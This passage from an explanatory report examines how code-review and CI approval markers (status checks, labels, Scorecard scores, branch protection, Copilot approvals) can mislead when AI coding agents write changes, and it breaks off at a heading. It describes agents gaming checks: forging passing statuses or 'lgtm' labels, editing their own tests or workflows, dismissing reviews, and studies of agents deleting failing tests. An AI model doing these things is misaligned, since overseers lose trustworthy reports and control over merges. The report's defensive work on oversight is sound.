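This marker is easier to forge than a label. A coding agent needs write access to that folder to do its job, so the session that changed the retry limit could also create the note. GitHub at least links a label or comment to an account. The operating system records an owner for each file, but if both sessions run under the same user, the owner doesn't identify which one wrote it. The note may also be left over from an earlier change, and if the folder is temporary, nobody can examine the file afterwards.

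Committing the file preserves what its author wrote but doesn't verify it. The file cannot contain the ID of its own commit, because that ID depends on the file's contents. It can include the previous commit's ID instead, but a program then has to confirm that only the file has changed since that commit.

An outside check would have to run under credentials that the authoring session cannot reach and store its result where that session cannot write. The result would have to name the commit reviewed, and the deployment script would have to check that it matches the commit about to be released. Recording the reviewing session's instructions would also help, since "passed" means little if the session was told only to check whether the code was tidy.

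A deployment script does not need a file reporting that the tests passed, because it can run the tests again on a machine the agent does not control. It cannot repeat a reviewer's judgement in the same way, because a second review by a language model may reach a different conclusion.

### How OpenSSF Scorecard counts labels as reviews

Approval markers also influence people outside the project through tools that measure its security. OpenSSF Scorecard scans a million open-source projects every week and gives each one scores from 0 to 10. People use the scores to decide which software to depend on. In its introduction to the tool, OpenSSF warns that the checks are rules of thumb that produce false positives and false negatives.

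One of them, Code-Review, looks for signs of human review in roughly the last 30 commits. Under its documented rules as of May 2024, a GitHub approval counts, as does a Prow label ("lgtm" or "approved") or the trailers "Reviewed-on" and "Reviewed-by", which the review system Gerrit adds to commit messages. If one account committed a change and another merged it, the check counts the second as the reviewer. If all the recent changes come from bots, it gives no score.

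Reviews by bots, including AI systems, do not count because, according to OpenSSF, they give no assurance of "a second person who understands the code change". This rule is hard to apply to labels. Prow is a bot that sets the label on behalf of a person, so a tool that ignored every label set by a bot would also ignore genuine reviews recorded through Prow. To tell them apart, the tool would have to find the comment containing the command and check who wrote it. In December 2025 a contributor, AdamKorcz, proposed code so that Scorecard would recognize approvals in the form Prow's users leave them, because the existing support did not extract the reviews. A maintainer asked whether the large proposal could be split, and by late January GitHub's automation had marked it as stale.

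The tool's output also doesn't match the documented scoring method. That method starts from 10 and deducts 7 points for one unreviewed change by a person, 3 more if there are several, and 3 if any bot's changes are unreviewed, so it can never produce a 5. Yet a test run on the operating system FreeBSD, quoted in OpenSSF's *BUG*, found 16 of 29 sets of changes approved and gave a score of 5, which fits a simple proportion. OpenSSF (2026) published a September 2026 result for version 5.5.0 in the same form: "Found 0/5 approved changesets", with a score of 0.

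Now suppose that an agent makes 30 changes through a developer's account, each in its own pull request, and adds "lgtm" to some of them. The same account merges them all, and there is no other sign of review. Scorecard would then give these scores:

| Pull requests the agent labelled | Score under the documented deductions | Score as a proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 of 30 | 0 | 5 |
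| 29 of 30 | 3 | 9 |
| 30 of 30 | 10 | 10 |

A project with no human review could therefore score 10 by either method, provided the agent uses the shared login and labels every change. If the agent instead used an account that Scorecard recognised as a bot, which would be more transparent, its changes would produce no score. OpenSSF's documentation acknowledges a related weakness, that a reviewer may be the author using a second account.

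The check can also miss real reviews. FreeBSD's developers write "Reviewed by:" with a space where Scorecard required a hyphen. They also link to reviews with full web addresses, and Scorecard read only the "https" at the start. As a result, it treated many unrelated commits as a single review and underestimated how much of the code people had reviewed.

A published score doesn't reveal such errors. For kube-state-metrics, a Kubernetes project, OpenSSF reports a Code-Review score of 10 and gives the reason "all changesets reviewed", with no further details. Someone deciding whether to use the software can't tell from this whether the evidence was formal reviews or labels, or which accounts supplied it.

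## Status checks and who may report a pass

In the payment example, the green status check was the only marker that came from a program that had run the code. But branch protection looks for a passing result with the right name. It doesn't run the tests or read their output. Depending on the settings, parties other than the test system may be able to report that result.

### From an upload to a green mark

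A status check begins when someone uploads a commit to GitHub. GitHub notifies the test system, which fetches the commit, runs the tests and sends back a result with the commit's ID, a name such as "test" and a state. The state is "queued" or "in progress" at first, then "completed", with a conclusion such as success or failure. If branch protection requires a check named "test", a pull request stays blocked until its latest commit has a passing result under that name.

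Many projects use GitHub Actions, the platform's built-in system for running tests and other tasks. It follows workflow files, which a project normally keeps in the same repository as its code. Each workflow has one or more jobs, and each job reports its own check.

Results are reported as either check runs or commit statuses. A check run can include detailed output, and only a GitHub App (a program registered with the platform under its own identity) can create one, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for check runs*. A commit status is simpler, and any user with push access can create one, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for commit statuses*. It has a state and a name, plus an optional description and link to the full test output, and GitHub does not require evidence that a test ran.

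GitHub archives check data after 400 days and deletes it 10 days later, so an auditor who examines an older merge needs a copy stored elsewhere.

### Tying a check to one app

GitHub's rule that write permission is enough to set any status check applies differently to check runs and commit statuses. An agent using a developer's login cannot create a check run, but it can create a commit status named "test", and branch protection accepts either format. In December 2021, GitHub introduced a setting that ties a required check to one app. The table shows what happens when a passing result named "test" arrives and the head commit has no other result with that name.

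| Who reports that "test" passed | Rule accepts any source | Rule accepts only the test system's app |
|---|---|---|
| The test system's app | Counts as a pass | Counts as a pass |
| Another app | Counts as a pass | Merge blocked |
| A user, through a commit status | Counts as a pass | Merge blocked |

Rules that existed before the change still accepted a result from any source unless an administrator edited them. By default, a newly required check accepted results only from the app that had most recently reported one for that check. An old repository may therefore have a weaker rule than a new one, even if both require a check with the same name.

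"Any source" is still an option in rulesets, GitHub's newer form of branch protection. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that the pull request's merge box still shows who set each status. That helps only if a person looks before merging.

If a check run and a commit status have the same name, GitHub requires both to pass, so a developer cannot hide a failed check run by posting a passing status. Since 31 March 2025, GitHub has also blocked workflows from using their own access tokens to change the conclusion of a check run that GitHub Actions created (GitHub, 2025).

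Tying a check to an app shows which program reported the result, but not which tests it ran. GitHub Actions counts as one app whatever workflow it runs, so the setting does not distinguish a thorough test job from an empty one with the same name. The setting also gives no protection if the agent has access to the app's credentials.

### Skipped jobs, summaries and old results

A required check can pass without its job having run, even when the result is genuine and comes from the right app. Branch protection accepts success, neutral and skipped as passing conclusions. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, in an edition for a server version that GitHub discontinued in July 2026, explains how skipping works. If a file path filter or an instruction in the commit message prevents a whole workflow from starting, its checks stay pending and the pull request remains blocked. If the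 workflow starts but a condition skips one job, that job reports success.

A failure earlier in the workflow can have the same effect. Suppose the payment team requires only "test", a job that runs after another job, "build". If "build" fails, GitHub skips "test", and the gate may let the change through. GitHub's remedy is to make the required job run regardless of how earlier jobs end, so that it can report their failure. Manji looked for this problem in the startup's records and found no required check that had ended as skipped or neutral.

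Scripts can miss failed tests if they rely on GitHub's "combined status" for a commit. GitHub calculates this summary from commit statuses, but GitHub Actions reports its results as check runs, which the summary leaves out. A commit can therefore fail its Actions tests and still have a combined status of success, for example because a service that builds preview websites reported a pass. At Manji's startup, a merge script that read this summary recorded failed tests as passing. Branch protection uses the named check instead, so this problem mainly affects scripts that teams write themselves.

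A pass can also belong to an older version of the code. GitHub requires a pass on the latest commit of the pull request, so each upload needs a new pass. But the main branch may have changed since the tests ran. If one pull request renames a function and another adds a call to the old name, the tests can pass on each but fail once both are merged. Under the "strict" setting, the default for required checks in rulesets, a pull request must include the latest main branch before it merges. The "loose" setting drops this requirement, so fewer test runs are needed.

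A merge queue tests pull requests in the combination in which they will merge. Administrators can require every entry in a group to pass, or only the last commit, which contains all the group's changes. With the second option, a change that fails by itself can enter the history if a later change in the same group repairs it. Someone who later goes back to that commit may find it doesn't work, even though the group passed.

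### Results from outside services on GitLab

GitLab is stricter than GitHub about which commit an outside service's result applies to. When someone updates a merge request, GitLab's term for a pull request, GitLab notifies the service, which runs its check and replies with a result and a commit ID. According to GitLab's *External status checks*, the platform rejects any reply that doesn't refer to the current head commit. GitHub stores a late result with the old commit, where branch protection ignores it but a carelessly written script might still find it.

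GitLab is less strict about who reports. Under the *External Status Checks API*, a user with the Developer role or higher can set the result, and according to the documentation, that user should also be allowed to approve the merge request. A coding agent that works through a developer's account may well meet both conditions. The result would name the right commit but might not come from the service named on the check.

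A failed external check blocks a merge only if the project has turned on the setting "Status checks must succeed", which is off by default.

### Changes that edit their own tests

All these settings protect the report of a test, but an agent can still change the test itself. Suppose the online shop had a test that failed if the payment function retried more than twice. After raising the limit to six, the agent could change the expected number in the same pull request, and the right app would then report a pass on the right commit.

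The edit might also be proper. If a developer asks for a limit of six, the old test has to change. A status check doesn't show whether the agent updated an outdated expectation or removed an inconvenient one.

The available averages do not suggest that agents weaken tests more often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which pull requests involving agents more often added tests, while people's more often modified or deleted existing ones. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Neither result shows whether a particular edit weakened a test. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) reviews literature in which researchers saw agents delete or edit failing tests instead of fixing the code.

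Wynter's own experiment measured a related shortcut. Wynter planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests, then asked agents to review the changes and fix any problems, five times for each pull request. The largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, eliminated all the planted violations in 80% of its 125 runs. But in 44 of those runs, it had deleted or emptied a file that the pull request added, or undone a renaming that was the point of the change. Only 45% of all runs ended with the violations gone and the added files still in place. A gate that checked only for violations would have passed those 44 runs too.

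When the agent received findings from a commercial checker that also warned about deleted files, Fable removed nothing in 125 runs. With the warning turned off, it removed something in 17 runs. Wynter's company sells the checker, so there is reason for some caution about the size of the benefit. The agents also couldn't run tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would tamper with a failing test.

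Even without tampering, the tests may run little of the code an agent changed. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests by five agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents changed in Java projects, but only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. A green check on one of those pull requests shows only that the change did not break anything the tests cover elsewhere.

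New tests written by the agent could fill the gap, but many of them check little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) classified 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit checks of the code's behaviour. Such a test may fail only if the code crashes. The classification relies on the form of the test code, so some tests may check more than it suggests.

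Agents also tend to use mocks more heavily, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*. A mock, such as a simulated bank, stands in for a real component. A simulated bank lets a test run without charging a real customer, but if it always answers, the test won't show what happens to the retry limit when an answer gets lost.

### Agents that change the pipeline along with the code

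A pull request can also change the workflow that runs the tests. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines how people handle agents' combined changes to application code and infrastructure, meaning the files that control how a project tests, packages and deploys its code.

The data were merged pull requests from June and July 2025, all from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. AIDev v5 supplied 21,855, all by agents, and MOSAIC-3M supplied 5,144, about half by agents and half by people. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests in each dataset mixed the two kinds of file, compared with 3.3% of people's. More than 70% of the agents' mixed pull requests changed a testing or deployment pipeline.

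Mixed changes tend to be larger, which could itself affect how people treat them. The researchers therefore paired each mixed pull request with one that changed only application code and had a similar number of application files. Both had to come from the same agent and match in programming language, part of the project and whether they changed tests. The researchers matched pull requests written by people in the same way. Ignoring bots, they counted a merge as silent if nobody but the author had commented or submitted a review.

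| Author and dataset | Silent merges, application code only | Silent merges, mixed changes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 21.5% | 19.0% | 79 |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 42.5% | 56.2% | 80 |
| Agents, AIDev v5 | 47.2% | 43.1% | 687 |

About half of the agents' mixed changes merged silently, compared with a fifth of people's. The agents' silent merges took a median of about half an hour, while their merges that received attention took roughly 16 hours in one dataset and 50 in the other. It is unclear whether touching infrastructure makes people review an agent's work more closely. When changes touched infrastructure, silent merges were slightly less common in AIDev v5 but more common in MOSAIC-3M, though the MOSAIC-3M result is based on only 80 pairs and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

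Soualhi and Suleiman tested one innocent explanation, that maintainers were merging changes they had asked their own agents to make. They looked at 2,232 MOSAIC-3M pull requests from contributors with no formal association with the project. People's pull requests received a review 82.7% of the time, compared with 63.6% for agents'. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests.

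That figure is easy to misread because it describes odds, the ratio of reviewed pull requests to unreviewed ones, which were about 4.8 to 1 for people and 1.7 to 1 for agents. The probability of review was 19 percentage points lower for agents, which is still a large difference. This comparison included every kind of pull request, not just mixed ones, and did not use the matched pairs. The researchers describe the study as causal, but here they could adjust only for differences they had measured, such as size, and not for the purpose of the change.

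Someone may have read a change carefully before merging or approving it without comment, and somebody with write access had to merge each outside contributor's change. The study covers only merged pull requests, and matching excluded about a third of the agents' mixed pull requests because they were too large to pair. The study also left out nearly all of Claude Code's pull requests in AIDev v5 because they lacked the list of changed files. The agents are now more than a year old, so the percentages may no longer hold.

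Soualhi and Suleiman argue that when a pull request alters the workflow that tests it and nobody reviews the change, the green check provides "zero independent assurance". They call this circular verification. The reasoning is sound if the edited workflow produces that check. But the study classifies files by their names and locations, so it doesn't show how many edits affected or weakened the check that the gate relied on. Roughly a quarter of the mixed changes touched no testing or deployment pipeline.

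### Required workflows outside the repository

A direct remedy for circular verification is to keep the workflow where the change's author cannot edit it. Since October 2023, organisations on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan have been able to require a workflow across many repositories. They can choose the version of the file by branch, tag or commit ID (GitHub, 2023). A commit ID is the safest choice, because anyone who can write to a branch can change the file there.

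The administrator names the repository that holds the workflow, and GitHub runs the workflow when someone opens a pull request or uploads a new commit to it. GitHub ignores any branch or path filters in the workflow file. An agent with write access only to the payment project could not change this workflow or limit when it runs.

The agent could still change the tests if the outside workflow runs the test files in the pull request. A team can keep its most important tests in the outside repository too. It can also run the main branch's copy of the tests against the new code. For the payment change, the old retry test would then fail, and a person would have to decide whether the new limit was intended. Some failures would be unnecessary, because legitimate changes often make old tests obsolete.

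### People as owners of pipeline files

Teams that can't move their workflows can require a person to approve changes to them. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring this approval from code owners, the people a project designates for particular files, and turning off automatic merging for changes to sensitive directories.

GitHub's rulesets can also require approvals from specific teams when a pull request changes certain files. An administrator can name up to 15 teams and require up to ten approvals from each. Setting the number to zero only adds the team to the pull request for information. For internal and private repositories on the Enterprise Cloud plan, a stricter rule can reject any upload that changes a listed path, unless the account has permission to bypass the rule.

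These rules work well for pipeline files, which most pull requests leave alone, but are less convenient for tests. A rule that matches file paths can't distinguish a new test from a weakened one, so a team would have to review both. If agents touch test files in nearly a quarter of their commits, the reviews could become a heavy load, and reviewers might start approving changes without reading them. A program that flags deleted tests and changed expected results could reduce the load, as long as the agent can't edit that program too.

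### Approval before an agent's workflows run

In April 2021, GitHub began to require someone with write access to approve workflow runs on pull requests from first-time contributors (GitHub, 2021). GitHub treats its own coding agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor in this respect. When Copilot uploads changes, the workflows don't start until a person presses "Approve and run workflows".

This approval permits running the code, not merging it. Like the labels some teams require before testing, it is meant to keep unread code away from the passwords and write access a test run may have. In its current documentation, GitHub advises people to inspect the changes before approving, especially changes to workflow files.

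In March 2026 GitHub began letting administrators turn this approval off for Copilot. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for a person slows testing of the agent's work. Approval remains the default, and GitHub warns that without it, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Write access includes permission to set status checks, so turning approval off can affect how far a team should trust its other markers. Doing so is easier to justify where workflows have no secrets and can only read the repository.

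If a workflow never runs, a pull request can be merged untested. Until June 2026, pull requests opened by github-actions[bot], the account that workflows use, could not start tests. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) acknowledges that people could merge them by accident. A user with write access can now approve the test run. A required check would also have prevented those merges, because a missing result blocks a pull request.

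The same month, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of broader controls called workflow execution protections. Administrators can use them to list the accounts that may start workflows and the events that may trigger them. By default, anyone with write access can start a workflow. The new rules let a team give an agent write access without letting it run workflows. GitHub presents them as a defense against attackers who edit workflow files, but an account on the list can still run a workflow it has altered.

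GitHub also holds for approval some runs that it considers suspicious. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* advises owners to check who started the run, what changed in the workflow files and which permissions the run requests, and to escalate unclear cases instead of approving them to clear the queue.

The pause for Copilot applies only if GitHub identifies the change as Copilot's. If another agent uploads the same code through an established developer's account, GitHub treats it as that trusted developer's work, and the workflows normally start at once.

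## Pull request approvals and branch protection

GitHub does not let the account that opened a pull request approve it. How much protection this gives depends on several optional settings and on whose account the agent uses.

### What a review records and how GitHub counts it

When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub stores the account that submitted the review, its state ("approved"), the ID of the commit under review and the time. GitHub also records the diff, the set of changes that the reviewer approved, according to its *About protected branches*.

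Branch protection counts approvals only from accounts with write permission. Approvals from other accounts do not affect the merge, but they still appear on the pull request, in a separate list that GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes.

A review that requests changes blocks the merge until the same reviewer approves. If that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the review, so by default an agent with write access can remove a reviewer's objection. Administrators can restrict dismissal to chosen people and teams. Rulesets gained this option in July 2026, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026). GitHub also blocks a merge while another open pull request with the same head commit has a pending or rejected review, so opening a second pull request for that commit does not bypass an objection.

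### What each setting stops

An administrator has to set up branch protection, and on GitHub's free plan it is available only for public repositories. Requiring a pull request does not automatically require anyone to approve it. The table assumes the agent has write access and the administrator has turned on each setting. In the last column, the agent works through a developer's account and has no access to anyone else's.

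| Setting | Agent with its own account | Agent using a developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | Another account must approve, possibly that of the developer who gave the agent the task | Another account must approve, and the developer's does not qualify |
| No self-approval (always on) | The agent cannot approve its own pull requests but can approve other people's | The agent cannot approve the developer's pull requests but can approve colleagues' in the developer's name |
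| Dismissal of stale approvals | Changes to the code cancel earlier approvals | The same |
| Approval of the last push by someone else | If the agent uploaded last, another account must approve, possibly the developer's | If the agent uploaded last, someone other than the developer must approve |
| Code owners or required teams | The agent cannot supply the approval unless it is on the list | The agent can supply it for colleagues' pull requests if the developer is on the list |
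| Merge queue | The agent can add a pull request only once it meets the other conditions | The same |
| Bypass list | The rules bind the agent unless it is on the list | The agent is exempt if the developer is |
| Right to change the rules | The agent lacks it unless an administrator grants it | The agent has it if the developer does |

### How an agent's own account can reduce the number of people involved

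In the payment example, the agent used the developer's login, so the developer's account could not approve the change. If the agent had used its own account, it would have been correctly listed as the author, but the developer could then have approved the change. This would be a real review if the developer read the code, and some teams may accept it. However, it would involve only one person, whereas two would have been required if the developer had changed the retry limit by hand. The developer who asked for the change is arguably the first of the two people the rule requires, even if an agent wrote it.

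Giving an agent its own account is still useful because the team can limit the agent's permissions, revoke its access without locking out a colleague, and find all its work later. A separate account also keeps it from approving colleagues' changes in the developer's name, as long as the agent can't use the developer's login.

A team that wants two people involved in every change an agent writes can require two human approvals. But a change written by a person then needs three people, the author and two approvers, because the required number of approvals does not vary with the author.

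### Commits that arrive after an approval

By default, an approval stays valid when new commits are pushed to the same pull request. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends changing this default because it lets developers add unreviewed code after approval, and warns that attackers could introduce dangerous code just before a merge. An agent could cause the same harm unintentionally, for example by pushing another fix after the reviewer has finished reading.

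With dismissal turned on, GitHub compares the current diff with the one it stored at the approval and cancels the approval if they differ. The diff can change even if the author uploads nothing, such as when someone presses "Update branch" or merges a related pull request into the target branch. Kubernetes developers complained about such repeated reviews in 2017. But dismissal is one of the few protections that work regardless of whose account the agent uses, as long as the agent cannot approve again through a reviewer's login.

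A milder option keeps earlier approvals but requires someone other than the last person who pushed to approve the latest changes. A reviewer who has already approved can meet this requirement by approving again. GitHub presents the option as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers. For teams worried that someone will add unapproved content to an approved pull request, GitHub considers dismissing earlier approvals safer.

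Suppose a colleague reviews the payment change, uploads a small correction and then approves the result. Under the last-push rule, that approval is not sufficient, because the colleague would be approving their own correction. If the colleague asks an agent with its own account to upload the correction, the colleague's approval can count. The rule covers only the latest upload, so someone who contributed earlier commits may still qualify as an approver.

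Third-party merge tools may evaluate these conditions separately. In June 2026, Mergify announced in *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* that its merge service would automatically add the last-push condition wherever a branch has it. A team whose merge tool is exempt from GitHub's rules needs to check which conditions the tool applies itself.

### Self-approval on GitLab, Gerrit and Azure DevOps

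GitHub doesn't let the account that opened a pull request approve it, but doesn't apply this rule to other accounts that added commits. GitLab has separate settings for the two cases. By default, the author of a merge request cannot approve it, but other people who added commits can, unless the project forbids it. In Gerrit, reviewers vote on each uploaded version of a change. The project decides which votes count and can ignore votes from the person who uploaded that version.

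Microsoft's Azure DevOps has a setting that lets people approve their own changes. The author can then give the only approval if one is required, or one of the two if two are required. Palo Alto Networks' *Requestors allowed to self-approve pull requests on default branch*, a rule in the security company's scanning product, flags this as a medium-severity problem and recommends turning the setting off. A team has to turn it off separately for reviewers the platform adds automatically.

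GitLab's stricter option comes closest to separation of duties because it prevents everyone who contributed code from approving it. But if an agent commits under its own account, GitLab does not record the person who directed it as a contributor, so that person can still approve.

### Code owners and teams made up only of people

A project names its code owners in a CODEOWNERS file, which matches file patterns to accounts or teams. If an administrator requires code owner review, at least one of a file's owners must approve any pull request that changes it. An agent with an ordinary user account can be listed as an owner, perhaps because the team wanted it to receive notifications, and its approval could then replace a person's.

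GitHub reads the CODEOWNERS file from the target branch, so a pull request cannot change its own code owners. Once merged, it can change the owners for later pull requests, so the CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too.

Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, recommends requiring one approval from a team that contains only people. It also advises against giving agents administrator or bypass permissions. Rulesets can require the team's approval directly. For the older branch protection rules, which can't do this, the company suggests making the team the code owner of every file. When reviews need specific expertise, a project can assign different owners to different files, such as a security team for login code.

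GitHub introduced the required reviewer rule for rulesets in November 2025. GitHub (2025) described CODEOWNERS as good for defining who owns code and the new rule as meant for enforcing policy. The rule became generally available in February 2026 (GitHub, *Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). It works only in repositories owned by an organisation, because personal accounts have no teams, and a team member's approval counts only if the team has write access.

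This approach does not depend on recognising every agent, because an unknown bot's approval leaves the pull request blocked unless the bot's account is in the team. However, if an agent gains access to a team member's login, its approval satisfies the rule, and an auditor may trust that approval more because the team contains only people.

### Merge queues, bypass lists and the right to change the rules

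Once a pull request has met the branch's requirements, anyone with write access, including an agent, can add it to the merge queue. The queue does not add a reviewer, and the existing reviewers approved only the pull request's own changes, so the queue's tests may be the only check on how those changes work with others. Charlie Labs notes that neither the queue nor automatic merging bypasses required approvals, but advises checking both in each repository because several sets of rules can apply at once.

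Administrators are exempt from the older branch protection rules by default. An administrator can apply the rules to administrators too by turning on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". A ruleset instead has a bypass list, which can include specific roles, teams or apps.

An agent that uses the account of someone exempt from the approval requirement can merge its work without any approval. This is dangerous, but it leaves a less misleading record than a forged review does. An auditor can search for merged pull requests that have no approval, but would have to distinguish a forged review from a real one.

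Anyone who can read a repository can view its rulesets, but only administrators and people with a special role can edit them. An agent with edit access can change the merge requirements themselves, and there is evidence that agents have changed protection settings. Organisations can define rulesets centrally, so that an agent with administrator rights to only one repository cannot change them.

By default, GitHub also blocks force pushes, which replace a branch's history, on protected branches. If they are allowed, a force push can point the branch at commits that nobody approved in a pull request, although the branch's other rules still apply.

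### Why permission to open a pull request can include permission to approve one

GitHub gives apps and access tokens a single write permission for pull requests, which covers both opening them and submitting reviews. An administrator who lets an agent open pull requests therefore also lets it review and approve those opened by other accounts, perhaps without intending to make it a reviewer.

A GitHub Actions workflow runs under its own bot account, so its approval of a pull request came from a different account than the author's. A developer could therefore use a workflow to supply the required approval and merge a change that no other person had reviewed. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting that let organisation administrators stop these approvals from counting. GitHub still allowed the approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

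That May, GitHub extended the setting to cover opening pull requests and named it "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests". This strengthened the protection for teams that didn't need workflows to do either. But because one setting controls both, a team that wants workflows to open routine updates must also let them approve pull requests. Requiring an approval from a team of people solves this, since a workflow's approval then doesn't meet the requirement.

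In February 2023, GitHub changed the default permissions of the workflow access token to read-only for new enterprises and for new organisations outside an enterprise. New organisations within an enterprise inherit its setting. Existing enterprises and organisations kept their broader permissions, so an administrator of an older organisation cannot assume that the token is read-only by default. A workflow file can also request more permissions than the default grants.

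### Copilot as the author

GitHub has a special rule to keep a second person involved when its own coding agent opens a pull request. If a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says another reviewer must approve before the merge. In the payment example, if Copilot had opened the pull request under its own name, the developer who requested it could not have been the only reviewer.

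In July 2025, GitHub told people who had assigned an issue to Copilot that they could not approve the resulting pull request. By May 2026, it was telling them that they could approve it, but that the approval would not count. Branch protection blocks the merge in both cases. Under the later description, though, a script that only searches for an approving review could accept one that GitHub would ignore.

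The rule applies to the person who asked for the pull request. Colleagues with write access can also direct Copilot by mentioning it in comments, and by default it pushes the resulting commits to the pull request's branch. Under GitHub's wording, a colleague who told Copilot how to rewrite half the change could apparently still give the required approval. That colleague is in a similar position to someone who adds commits to another person's pull request.

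Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that each Copilot commit names the person who assigned the task as a co-author. Copilot can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", and branch protection and required checks still apply to its work. Other companies' agents can record similar information, but GitHub's documented exclusion applies only to Copilot, so a team using another agent has to make its own rule about whether the person who assigned the task may approve the result.

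Since June 2026, searching GitHub for a person's pull requests has also returned those Copilot opened at that person's direction. GitHub scheduled the same change to API searches for 16 July (*Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026). The change makes it easier to find the work someone is responsible for, but anyone using the search to count code that people wrote by hand now has to separate out Copilot's pull requests.

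### Copilot as the approver

Copilot also has a separate review agent. In July 2026, GitHub still described all of the agent's reviews as comments, which neither counted as approvals nor blocked a merge. Since a preview began in September, every review has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone does not count toward the required number of approvals.

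GitHub provides controls for actual approvals, which are off by default, at three levels:

- An enterprise can forbid approvals everywhere or let its organisations decide.
- An organisation can turn them on for all or selected repositories, turn them off, or leave the choice to repository administrators.
- A repository administrator can turn them on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

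The online shop could therefore let Copilot approve documentation but require a person for the payment function.

A new commit cancels a person's approval only if the stale-review setting is on, but GitHub mentions no such condition for cancelling Copilot's approval. Copilot reviews the new version automatically only if it is set to review every push. Otherwise, someone has to request another review.

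The source of Copilot's review instructions became more important once these approvals could count. Copilot reads the instructions from project files such as AGENTS.md. Until July 2026, it used the version on the target branch, which the team had already accepted. GitHub (2026) then switched to the pull request's own branch so that people could test new instructions before merging them. As a result, someone who submits a change can also edit the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it.

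This is a reasonable convenience when a review is only advisory, but when an approval permits a merge, it resembles the circular verification that Soualhi and Suleiman described for tests. Administrators can reduce the risk by keeping instruction files outside the paths Copilot may approve and requiring a human code owner to approve changes to them. Organisation owners can also put instructions in the organisation's settings, where a pull request cannot change them.

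GitHub excludes dependency files such as package.json and Gemfile.lock from Copilot's review, along with log files and SVG images. Dependency files determine which outside code a project installs, so Copilot's approval should not be enough for changes to them. Teams often want to automate dependency updates because they are frequent and small, but Copilot could approve a pull request without having reviewed the dependency file it changes.

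Whoever requests a Copilot review can also choose how thorough it is. A "Lite" review looks for common problems, while "Balanced", the default, uses a stronger model for more complex analysis. The requester's choice overrides the repository's default. Copilot's overview comment shows which level it used, so a person can check the level before relying on the approval.

In August 2026, shortly before the approval preview, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's coding agent. That announcement concerned reviews and does not establish whether the review agent's approval can satisfy the rule for the coding agent's work. According to GitHub, a user can already pass a review comment to the coding agent, which can commit the suggested fix to the same pull request. If the review agent's approval also counts, one company's agents could write, correct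 and approve a change. GitHub advises supplementing Copilot's reviews with a person's.

### Whether a second bot account makes the approval independent

In a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user described an automation that approved low-risk pull requests and assigned reviewers to riskier ones. The self-approval rule stopped it from approving pull requests opened by other Cursor automations, including the small documentation updates that the user most wanted to merge without human involvement.

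Cursor replied that all its automations used one account, cursor[bot], and that GitHub does not let an account approve its own pull request. The company suggested attributing the new pull requests to the user's account or running the approving agent through a separate GitHub app. It also had a request in its backlog to let users configure the attribution.

The self-approval rule compares accounts, so it can wrongly block or allow an approval. It blocks approval between two automations that share an account, even if they have different instructions and examine the code in separate sessions, but allows it between two copies of the same agent with the same instructions if they use different accounts.

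Cursor's first suggestion would make the record less accurate, showing a person as the author and a bot as the approver although an automation wrote the change and perhaps nobody had read it. It would also prevent the user from approving the pull request, because GitHub would consider it the user's own. A separate app is the better choice because it keeps the names accurate and lets a team give the two agents different permissions. However, the new account does not by itself make the review independent.

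To judge whether an approval is independent, a team needs to know who controls the approving agent and what that agent examines. If the authoring agent can use the reviewer's credentials or edit its instructions, the second account adds very little, because one agent then controls both of the keys that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted kept apart. If the reviewer sees only the author's summary, it may repeat the author's mistakes. Agents that use the same model may also overlook the same problem, even in separate sessions. A second review can still catch errors in any of these cases, but the account names are no evidence of its quality.

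The Cursor user may not have needed a second approver. If a team is willing to merge small documentation changes without human approval, it can make that exception openly. The required reviewer rule accepts patterns that exclude files, so a ruleset can leave out the general approval requirement and require a team of people to approve only changes outside a documentation folder. The history would then show documentation changes without approvals, and anyone who can read the repository could look up the rule that allowed them. The team would have to keep files such as AGENTS.md out of the exception, because they look like documentation but contain instructions that agents follow.

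## Ticket states and the approval rules auditors apply

Many companies record permission to release a change in a ticket, outside the platform that holds the code. A change ticket, or change request, describes a proposed change and moves through states such as "awaiting approval", "approved" and "closed". Each move between states is called a transition. Two widely used ticket systems, Atlassian's Jira and ServiceNow, can hold back a deployment until someone approves a ticket. Auditors also use tickets as evidence that a company controls its changes.

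### How a ticket releases a deployment

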